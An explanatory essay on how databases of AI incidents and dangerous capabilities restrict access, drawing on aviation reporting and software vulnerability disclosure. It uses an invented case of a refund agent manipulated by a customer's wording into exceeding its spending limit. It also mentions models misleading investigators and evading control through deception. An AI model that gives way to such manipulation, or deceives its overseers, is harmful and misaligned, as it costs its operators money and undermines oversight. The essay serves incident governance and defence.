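# Access tiers for databases of dangerous AI capabilities and failure modes

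## What these databases hold and who uses them

AI companies, government agencies, universities and non-profit groups keep databases of how AI systems fail, what dangerous things they can do and how people misuse them. Some of these databases are public, while others are open only to member companies, to officials, or to researchers who have passed a check of their identity and purpose. An access tier is a group of readers who may see the same records, or the same parts of records, under the same conditions. Tiers exist largely because a description of a failure that helps people prevent it can also help someone cause it.

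An invented record shows the difficulty. A delivery company uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as writing text, to handle refund requests. One weekend a customer finds a form of wording that makes the agent ignore its spending limit, and the agent pays out €40,000 before an employee notices. Many other firms run agents on the same underlying model, and the wording works on those too. An engineer at the delivery company writes the case up:

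| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent; name and version of the underlying model |
| Harm | €40,000 in false refunds |
| Cause | The model gives way to one kind of wording, and nothing outside the model checked the amount |
| Fix | A separate program now blocks payments above the limit |
| Steps to reproduce | The exact wording, with logs |
| Reporter | The engineer's name and employer |

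The developer of the model wants nearly all of this, especially the exact wording, without which it would struggle to find out why the model fails or test whether a change has helped. A regulator wants to know how much money was lost, how quickly the company noticed and how many other firms run the same model. A customer of one of those firms wants to know whether her own account is at risk and doesn't need the logs. The keeper of the database can't easily divide the record among these readers, because outside researchers count as members of the public for most purposes but need the exact wording as much as the developer does to check that the fix works, and thieves need it just as much.

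### Five kinds of record

People often call everything in these databases an "incident", which hides differences that matter for access.

*Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces a definition of an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The refund case is an incident because someone lost property. For questions of access, it makes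 sense to also count as incidents events in which a system broke a control that its operators had set, even if nobody was harmed, because an attacker can learn just as much from them.

Definitions of an AI incident differ. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts "near harm" events, while the European Union's AI Act requires actual harm for what it calls a serious incident. The same event can therefore be recorded in one place but not another.

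A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The customer's attempt would have been a near miss if the separate payment check had been in place that weekend. Most of the events we can learn from are probably near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. Nobody knows whether AI follows the hospital proportions, and it would be hard to find out. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses, and archives that draw on press reports will presumably miss most of them because the press rarely covers events like a blocked refund.

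A misuse case documents a person using an AI system to cause or attempt harm. The refund case is a misuse case as well as an incident because the customer acted on purpose. Misuse records are awkward because they describe methods that someone with bad intentions has already chosen and found worth using. Wei and Heim consider information about safety hazards critical for others to learn from, but warn that sharing information about security vulnerabilities, and perhaps misuse, carries its own risks.

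A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system or its safeguards go wrong, in this case the model's weakness for a certain wording. Wei and Heim call this an "issue" or "flaw" and place it at the start of a chain in which a system with the flaw meets the outside world and the result is either a near miss or a harmful event. An incident is over once it has happened, but anyone who knows of a failure mode can use it until someone removes it. Removing it can take a while. Wei and Heim note that developers can often patch a security hole in ordinary software, but AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself.

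A capability finding is a result, usually from a test, showing that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not any event has occurred. Most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they can serve defence or research as well as serious harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting such findings to the US government, follows a 2023 US executive order in defining them as high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought such definitions too vague. A vague definition can lead companies to report everything because they fear liability, or to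 report little because they fear that a report will fall outside legal protection.

### The fields, and what a keeper can hide

The OECD has made the most detailed public attempt to standardise what a record contains. Perset and colleagues collected 88 candidate fields from four existing schemes and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The optional fields include the system's name and version, the organisation behind it, the actions taken afterwards, and the steps to reproduce the event.

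A report can therefore be complete under this scheme if it identifies the person who sent it but not the system that failed. This is reasonable for a form open to everyone, since a victim often cannot know which model a company was running, but it means submitters may skip the fields a developer would want most. The OECD's table also specifies the format and options for each answer, but has no column for who may read it.

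Templates from other bodies vary in what they cover. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the European Commission's form, which concentrates on identifying the exact product, with a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that adds detailed technical documentation. They attribute the variation to disagreement about what a report is for. Some people want it to contain enough information to analyze causes, while others want only enough to show that an investigation is worthwhile.

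A keeper can restrict a whole record, so that outsiders do not learn that it exists, or only some of its fields. In the refund case, field-level restriction would let anyone read that an agent paid out €40,000 because no separate check was in place, while only the model's developer and the affected firms saw the wording. Researchers could still count such cases and follow trends. The weakness of this approach is free text, because a description or an uploaded log can easily reveal what the keeper has blanked out in another field. Someone has to read every entry to check for this.

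### Information hazard and uplift

The standard term for the risk that worries a database's keeper is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Three of Bostrom's subtypes apply directly to databases.

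A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, on a far smaller scale, the wording in the refund record. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Knowing that a fission bomb was possible was useful to anyone who might try to build one, and a capability finding stripped of all detail can be useful in the same way. An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts that are already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do damage, and a public database sorted by severity shortens that search.

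Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A database field marked "withheld" might attract some of the same interest. Bostrom catalogued the risks information can pose but expressly declined to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so calling a record an information hazard is not enough to justify restricting it.

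Uplift is how much a piece of information or a tool adds to what a person could already do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyses it for published AI research, and the reasoning mostly applies to database records too. The paper's central term is "counterfactual possession", meaning that the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less uplift publication gives. Publication also gives little uplift to people who could not apply the knowledge. Most of the uplift goes to people who can use a method but could not find it themselves.

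The benefit to defenders similarly depends on whether they would have known about the problem without the record and, if not, on how many people will now work on a solution, whether one exists, and how much it costs to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. He knew of no fully effective remedy except giving up master keys, so owners who read about it were warned of a problem that was expensive to fix.

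Suppose the refund wording has been circulating on an internet forum for a month. The thieves have it and most of the firms do not, so a public record mainly helps the firms, though it may also draw attention to the wording. Now suppose that only one customer knows the wording and that the other firms need six weeks to install a payment check. Publishing the record on the first day would give thieves six weeks to use it. The danger of the same record therefore depends on what is already public and how fast defenders can act. Both change, so a decision about access made in March may be wrong by June.

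Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publication is harmless because some other group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, everything would be published. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question is a little inconsistent with the rest of their framework, which is about marginal effects, but it seems right for a database keeper, who makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times. The framework lists factors to consider but gives no way to measure them, and it leaves out the non-security benefits of openness.

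### Means of restriction

Keepers have seven main ways of limiting what a reader learns, and they often combine several:

- De-identification: the keeper removes details that show who reported an event or who took part in it.
- Delay: the record becomes public later. An embargo is an agreed period during which a report stays with a limited group, and coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public afterwards.
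- Routing: a clearinghouse receives reports, sorts them and passes each one to the people who can act on it.
- Membership: only organisations that have joined, and accepted the rules, can read the records.
- Legal confidentiality: a law or contract forbids those who hold a record to pass it on.
- Withholding: the keeper publishes part of the material and releases the rest to nobody.
- Graded credentials: the more hazardous the material, the more a reader must prove about identity, purpose and institution. A reader who has passed such a check is a vetted user.

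Removing names from reports and limiting who can read them are separate decisions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists all four combinations for AI incidents: public or private, with or without names. It also proposes that a neutral third party collect private reports under a non-disclosure agreement with each company and remove the identifying details. Even with names removed, attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

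There is still little agreed practice on who can access AI records or how they should be handled. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found no standard mechanism for sharing incident data among agencies, companies, researchers and the public, and recommended defining access controls. More than a year later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed tiered access, membership criteria and handling rules for near misses among its suggested projects.

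### Why developers under-report

These databases can only hold failures that someone records. Some go unrecorded because the company never notices them. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. The larger obstacle is that companies have little reason to disclose the failures they do notice. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* points out that the organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides, while the benefits go to everyone who learns from it.

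Suppose 21 firms run agents like the refund agent, and each discovers one failure a year. Publishing a failure costs the firm €100,000 in lost business but saves each of the other 20 firms €40,000. If all of them publish, each loses €100,000 and avoids €800,000 in losses. But each firm is €100,000 better off keeping quiet, whatever the others do, and if all 21 keep quiet, each ends up €700,000 worse off than if all had published. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) calls incident sharing "a classic collective action problem" and adds that distrust makes it worse, because a developer has no assurance that its competitors will share similar incidents.

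Developers and the firms that deploy their models have detailed logs of their own failures but see little of anyone else's, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurance perspective. Academic and non-profit groups can study the whole industry, but only through public information, which is biased and lacks detail. Insurers could in principle combine both kinds of information, but they have tended to keep data to themselves when they thought it gave them a pricing advantage.

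Whether anyone submits a report also depends on who will read it. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies to account. They find that few systems do both, because a company that expects a fine or lawsuit will not volunteer details others could learn from. Individual employees fear reprisals even when reporting is anonymous.

Restricted access can therefore serve two different purposes, keeping dangerous details from attackers and making reporting low-risk enough that records exist at all. Each requires hiding different fields. The delivery company that lost the money would most like to hide its own name and the engineer's, which don't interest the thief. The thief does want the wording, but the wording does little further harm to the company's reputation once its name is off the record.

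## Public AI incident archives and their model in aviation

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no access tiers. Anyone can search it or download all of it without giving a name or a reason. It can be this open largely because its records are based on public documents, usually press reports. By contrast, some of the aviation systems that inspired it collect unpublished information.

### How a record gets into the AIID

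McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the AI field had no shared record of its failures. He modeled his public archive of AI incidents on the accident files of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and on a public list that gives each known software vulnerability a number everyone can cite. Collection began in 2018, at first through keyword searches on Google, and the archive opened to the public in November 2020. It started as a project of the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it.

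Suppose a newspaper reports the €40,000 refund case. A reader pastes the link into the AIID's submission form, adds the article's title, author, date and full text, and marks it as an incident. An editor then checks the report against the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. A report doesn't qualify if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but the refund case easily meets this and the other requirements.

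The editor next searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is none, the editor creates an incident with a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The record would name the delivery company, but for a private person whose identity adds nothing, the guide suggests using a class such as "elderly scam victims" instead. The editor includes the full text of the article because Atherton and McGregor treat copying a report as preserving evidence. If the newspaper had printed the exact wording that fooled the agent, the archive would keep it.

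Later material is sorted by what it describes:

- A second article about the refunds, or a lawsuit over them, is another report attached to the same incident.
- If a different firm on the same model loses money to similar wording, its loss can be a variant: a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms.
- An article warning that refund agents could be fooled, with no actual case, is an issue.

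In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced issues and variants as categories after a backlog built up of reports that described risks but no event. They wanted variants partly to assemble large sets of inputs that had produced harm, which developers could use for testing. Such a set would be valuable to developers, but in a fully public archive it would also give attackers a list of things to try, a risk they don't discuss.

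Readers can search the full text of every report and filter the results. McGregor gives the example of a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches for "translate" and finds reports about a man whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them", as well as reports on ways to reduce the risk, such as labelling machine translations clearly.

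On 21 September 2026, the newest incident on the front page of the AI Incident Database was number 1697. The real total is probably a little lower because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers. The archive is growing faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and later counted 148 between May and July. The database names only two incident editors, and one of them, Daniel Atherton, is credited with contributing 902 of the incidents. Its first group of corporate sponsors joined only in January 2026, led by Trustible (2026), which sells AI governance software and promised to stay out of editorial decisions.

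### What press reports leave out

The AIID accepts reports of near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage, as when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't count. A refund blocked by the delivery company's own payment check probably wouldn't count either, so the archive generally excludes cases in which built-in safeguards worked.

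Failures inside companies are mostly missing as well. By default, the guide excludes model errors that stay within testing or private drafting, and demonstrations of security weaknesses that nobody has exploited. A capability finding therefore can't normally be listed as an incident. A published finding may be listed as an issue, but the AIID will never receive one that stays in a developer's internal test results.

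Even recorded failures tend to lack the detail an engineer needs. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID as of March 2025 and accepted the criticism that it falls short of its original aim of technical learning. To fill this gap, the AIID had invited developers and deployers to explain what went wrong, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had any such response. Richards and colleagues contrast this with a study of the first self-driving car crash to kill a pedestrian, which identified 24 separate sources of risk. That study could be so detailed because official investigators had published their findings, but most AI incidents have no official investigator.

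They think the archive is better at showing how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a failure. They found that having an identifiable company to blame doesn't make a formal response more likely. Many incidents drew few or no responses even though a large technology company had both built and deployed the system.

Atherton warns that clusters in the archive partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, the 2026 records include a large group from Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton and McGregor also expect wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language stories to be over-represented, and they caution against treating incident counts as safety rates.

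For an archive with no restrictions, however, depending on the press has an advantage, because news reports can leave out details that would help someone repeat an attack. A journalist writing about the refund agent would probably say that a customer had talked it into paying and leave out the logs. This filter is unreliable, since nobody designed it to protect anyone. One AIID record from May 2026 is about a trading bot that a user induced to transfer $200,000 in tokens, and the record's title alone reveals the general form of the trick.

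### Other public archives

AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of AI "incidents and controversies", works much like the AIID. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes its six-step process, which runs from detecting a story to publishing an entry in an online spreadsheet. AIAAIC's access levels mainly separate people who can view the spreadsheet from those who can comment on it or change it.

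The OECD monitor is far larger because software assembles it from a news feed. Two copies of its page from September 2026 showed totals of about 17,000 and 17,600. It also has a lower threshold for inclusion. One entry that month reported that China's minister of state security had warned about AI threats. That entry would not meet the AIID's requirement for a specific event. Software also writes an explanation of why each entry counts as an incident or a hazard.

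The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort records from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. It does not collect its own reports.

| Archive | Where records come from | Who or what classifies them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' research, mostly press | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1697 (September 2026) |
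| AIAAIC | Public submissions and volunteers' research, mostly press | Volunteer editors | Over 1,100 entries (July 2023) |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | Software | About 17,000 incidents and hazards (September 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AIID's records | A language model | Depends on the AIID |

All four depend on the press, directly or indirectly, so a trend that appears in several of them may reflect changes in news coverage rather than in incidents. They also define harm differently, so their totals can't be added together or easily compared.

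### Aviation's open and closed records

Civil aviation in the United States has several reporting systems, with different rules about who can read them. The NTSB's accident files are largely public. Operators must report serious accidents, and investigators then work out the causes, with help from flight recorders, and publish their evidence and conclusions. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public, so it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts instead.

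Accident files contain nothing about a hazard until it has caused an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

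The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such events. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is open to pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, and has received well over a million reports.

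A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace has ten days to file a report with NASA. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone with questions. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name and contact details, which serves as proof of filing, and keep no copy. If the FAA later discovers the violation by other means, it can still record the violation but will normally impose no fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has no recent record of violations, and it excludes accidents and crimes.

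NASA puts a minority of the reports into a public database. Analysts first remove the names of people and airlines, give the month instead of the day, and replace the time with a six-hour window. They keep the pilot's account of what happened, often at length. NASA also reports urgent hazards, again without names, to the FAA and others who can act on them.

The most restricted system is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA launched in 2007. Airlines contribute data from flight recorders and their employees' internal safety reports, and MITRE, a non-profit research company, was chosen to hold and combine them. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings, for example, with the group average, but can't look up a competitor's rate. The public and most outside researchers see only general findings. Airlines would be unlikely to share such detailed records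 of their own mistakes without these limits.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

McGregor writes that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and credits this partly to the industry's study of its own failures. The fall is real, but the figure comes from a blog and doesn't show how much of the fall is due to databases. Over the same decades, airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators, and instruments that warn pilots of nearby terrain and other aircraft. Richards and colleagues write that people attribute much of the progress to shared databases, but their source is McGregor.

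The evidence that ASIAS improves safety has a similar weakness. A joint team of US airlines and government agencies reported that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS existed only at the end of that period, so it can't explain much of the drop. But the team chose its safety measures by studying past accidents, which is reasonable evidence that the open accident files helped.

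ASRS is harder still to evaluate because nobody knows what would have happened without it. It has led to fixes for individual hazards, such as confusing charts and runway markings. But pilots choose whether to report, and the promise of protection encourages them to report some kinds of events more than others, so researchers can't tell from the number of reports whether a problem is getting worse.

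Collecting records isn't enough to prevent accidents. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, on the approach to Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other around that airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. The helicopter route had stayed open even though these data were available.

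I take the overall case for aviation reporting to be good but mostly circumstantial.

### Obliging, inviting and allowing people to report

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on aviation, medicine and computer security to propose three channels for reporting AI incidents. Organisations would have to report certain serious incidents through the first, usually to a government agency, and could report others voluntarily through the second. The third would be open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups, as the AIID is now. Frase sits on the board of the AIID's parent organisation. All three channels would collect the same minimum set of fields, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant cases, as the NTSB does.

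The best evidence cited for mandatory reporting comes from hospitals. New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The comparison probably overstates the effect, since the voluntary scheme was meant for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. In another cited example, US regulators investigated 42 crashes likely to have involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021, then logged 522 crashes in under two years once manufacturers had to report them. But investigating a crash takes much more work than logging a report, so the two numbers measure different things. Mandatory reporting very likely produces more records, but how many more is unclear.

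The proposal does not specify how the data would be shared, which is important if one body holds both news reports and a company's internal logs.

New York's new reporting law covers the developers of the most expensive AI models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to the law for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that many agents run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate. The developer of such a model can't observe what goes wrong with it, a problem that aviation hardly has. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that adapt and deploy the model. They also want cheaper reporting and clear rules on conflicts of interest.

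Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Dixon and Frase suggest an AI equivalent of the flight recorder. If Matias and Zhang are right, the recorder should log what the system did, and investigators should be wary of the system's own explanation.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

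Suppose a pilot tells the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) that she misread a sign at night and nearly crossed an active runway. Other pilots can learn from her report, and the airport can move the sign. An attacker gains almost nothing from it, because the danger came from an honest mistake by someone already at the controls. By contrast, anyone who reads the refund wording can use it.

ASRS can therefore publish detailed accounts of what went wrong after removing the names. Removing the names from the refund record would leave the wording in.

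Removing names from reports would also protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots. A report from one of many thousands of airline pilots is hard to trace, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a detailed account of a model's failure might identify its developer to anyone in the industry. The immunity is also difficult to copy. The FAA can offer it because the FAA controls the penalty pilots fear most, the suspension of their licence. AI engineers have no licence to lose and worry instead about being fired or sued. An AI version of ASRS would therefore need protection against employers and courts, which no safety agency can grant by itself.

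Aviation has records that would help an attacker, such as the results of airport screening tests. US rules class these as sensitive security information and limit access to people with a need to know. These records resemble the refund wording much more closely than any report a pilot sends to NASA.

Most of what public AI archives now hold is less dangerous than that. Of the 148 incidents the AIID added between May and July 2026, Atherton placed 19 in a group about errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, and 18 in a group about robotaxis, robots and other physical systems. Only 11 were in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, where steps to reproduce an incident would most obviously help an attacker. These groupings are rough and don't measure how common each kind of failure is, but they suggest that closing a whole archive to protect a few technical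 details would keep a great deal of harmless information from the public.

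## Software vulnerability databases and delayed publication

Software security is a closer match for the refund wording than aviation is. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone get around the limits its owner set, and a precise description of one helps anyone who wants to break in. Companies and researchers still publish tens of thousands of these descriptions a year, and they limit the danger mainly by delaying publication, preferably until a fix exists.

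### From private report to public entry

Suppose a researcher finds that strangers can log in to a payment program without a password. She reports this privately to the company that makes the program and includes a reproducer (code or steps that trigger the flaw). The company confirms the flaw and starts fixing it. If other firms build the program into their own products, the company may also tell them, under an embargo, so they can prepare updates.

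Meanwhile an authorised body, often the company itself, reserves a number for the flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. People can then use the number to refer to the flaw without describing it. On the agreed day the company releases the fix, and the CVE entry becomes public with a short description, the affected versions and links to further information. MITRE runs the CVE system, mostly with US government money.

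The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then adds the entry to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For years NIST's analysts tried to "enrich" every entry with a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. A company with thousands of programs needs this information to work out which flaws affect it and which to fix first. Neither database normally contains the reproducer, though an entry may link to a page that does.

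*Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse et al., 2010) called this approach "responsible disclosure", though most people now call it coordinated disclosure. The paper contrasted it with "full disclosure", in which the researcher gives everyone the details at once. Under coordinated disclosure, a company that can keep a flaw private indefinitely has little reason to fix it quickly, so many researchers set a deadline.

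The best-known disclosure deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. From 2021, its *90+30 policy* gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, another 30 days for the update to reach users. Companies had seven days to fix flaws that attackers were already using.

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also published part of each record early. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it names the company and product and gives the report date and the deadline. CyberScoop reported that the aim was to shorten the gap between the original fix and its arrival in other companies' products. One October 2026 entry in the public list, *Reporting Transparency*, identifies the product only as "macOS Frameworks". An attacker probably learns very little from that, because it covers so much code.

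### Labels for sharing during an embargo

People who share an embargoed report need a quick way to say who else may see it. They use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which has five labels:

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
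| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If the developer of the refund model sent the wording to a bank under TLP:AMBER, the bank could warn business clients that run similar agents. Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the bank could tell only its own staff, so someone else would have to warn those clients.

The labels have no legal force, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out, and work only while everyone cooperates. In one week of October 2026, details of a serious flaw appeared on a public forum a day early, and a batch of Linux bugs went to a public mailing list instead of the private one. After the first leak, security firms raced to reproduce the flaw. According to the security company Akamai, one researcher published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attempts to exploit the flaw began before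 most administrators knew about it.

### Does publication lead to attacks?

Economists and information-systems researchers have studied vulnerability disclosure since the early 2000s. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that record break-in attempts. They compared secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and published flaws with one. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. Patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then faded, while patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. The most likely explanation for the spike is that attackers study a patch to see what it repairs.

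Publishing a flaw also affects how quickly the software company patches it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from two organisations that published flaws. They estimated that once a flaw was public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) examined security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. When researchers had published a flaw immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2015) also found that full disclosure brought attacks forward, but it found no change in their total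 volume. The shift in timing was greater when many flaws were being reported, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders.

These studies suggest that publication mostly changes when attacks happen, which is harmful if defenders take longer to respond than attackers do. None was an experiment, and the flaws that researchers choose to publish immediately may differ from the rest in ways that also attract attackers. Monitoring tools are also better at detecting attacks on flaws already described, which could make publication look more dangerous than it is.

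### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Active Protections Program to tell selected security firms about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the patches. The firms sign a confidentiality agreement and use the time to prepare updates that detect or block attacks on their customers. Without this head start, they would begin work at the same time as attackers studying the patch.

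In March 2012, attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online within days of the patch. It seemed to match code that Microsoft had given to members of its Active Protections Program. Microsoft later expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its agreement.

The 2025 case is less clear. A researcher demonstrated flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft warned the programme's members in the two weeks before the July patches. Microsoft later found attempted attacks dating from 7 July, the day before the patches came out. The patches were incomplete, and attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, later broke into hundreds of organisations. Whoever made the first attempts can't have learned about the flaws by studying the patches, which weren't out yet. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked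 the details, but no public evidence proves that one did. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves or learned something from the contest.

Microsoft restricted the programme without waiting for proof of a leak. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive code demonstrating a flaw. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. This created a lower tier within the programme, based on what a member's government could demand rather than on anything the member had done. Customers of the affected firms presumably now get protection later, even if those firms never leaked anything.

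### How AI strained embargoes in 2026

An embargo helps only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before it ends. Shevlane and Dafoe call this problem counterfactual possession, and AI tools have made it much more common. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published patch into a working attack in half an hour. These are anecdotes, but larger organisations report the same trend.

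Open-source embargoes can break even without AI, because projects often have to write their fixes in public. In May 2026 the Linux security team was keeping a serious flaw, known as Dirty Frag, private until the 12th so that distributors could prepare patches. On the 7th, a developer outside the embargo published a closely related flaw they had spotted in a public code change. The developer told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*) that no AI had been involved and that nobody can break an embargo they never agreed to.

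The Linux kernel project now treats any bug found with AI as already public, since several researchers often report the same bug within a day. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (It's FOSS) explains that the reporter publishes the fix with a description that leaves out how to exploit the flaw, and sends the reproducer privately to the maintainers. For other bugs, the usual limit on secrecy is seven days.

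The kernel project uses field-level restriction, and Anand's experiment shows its limits. If a model can work out the reproducer from the fix in half an hour, hiding the reproducer mostly stops people who lack the tools or patience to try. The refund record could have the same weakness, because a reader who learns that the model gives way to "one kind of wording" might be able to have another model generate candidates until one works.

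Others have kept the embargo but shortened it:

| Organisation | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME, a desktop system for Linux | 90 days | 30 days, for reports from August 2026 |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a fix | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for the rest |

Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026) notes that GNOME's maintainers usually fixed a valid report within weeks or left it until the deadline, so the last two months of secrecy did little good. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes a stricter change, in which the team no longer adds time for users to install a fix and will publish on schedule even if there is no fix. Companies that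 receive many of Project Zero's reports feared that they would have to fix the bugs it reports before more serious ones. Some might also stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline.

In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic justified its shorter deadlines by saying that models can now help write fixes and that different models increasingly find the same bugs. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected that volunteers who maintain software will burn out. He has a point, because the 2010 finding that publication speeds up patches came from a period with far fewer reports, and a deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to work on fixes.

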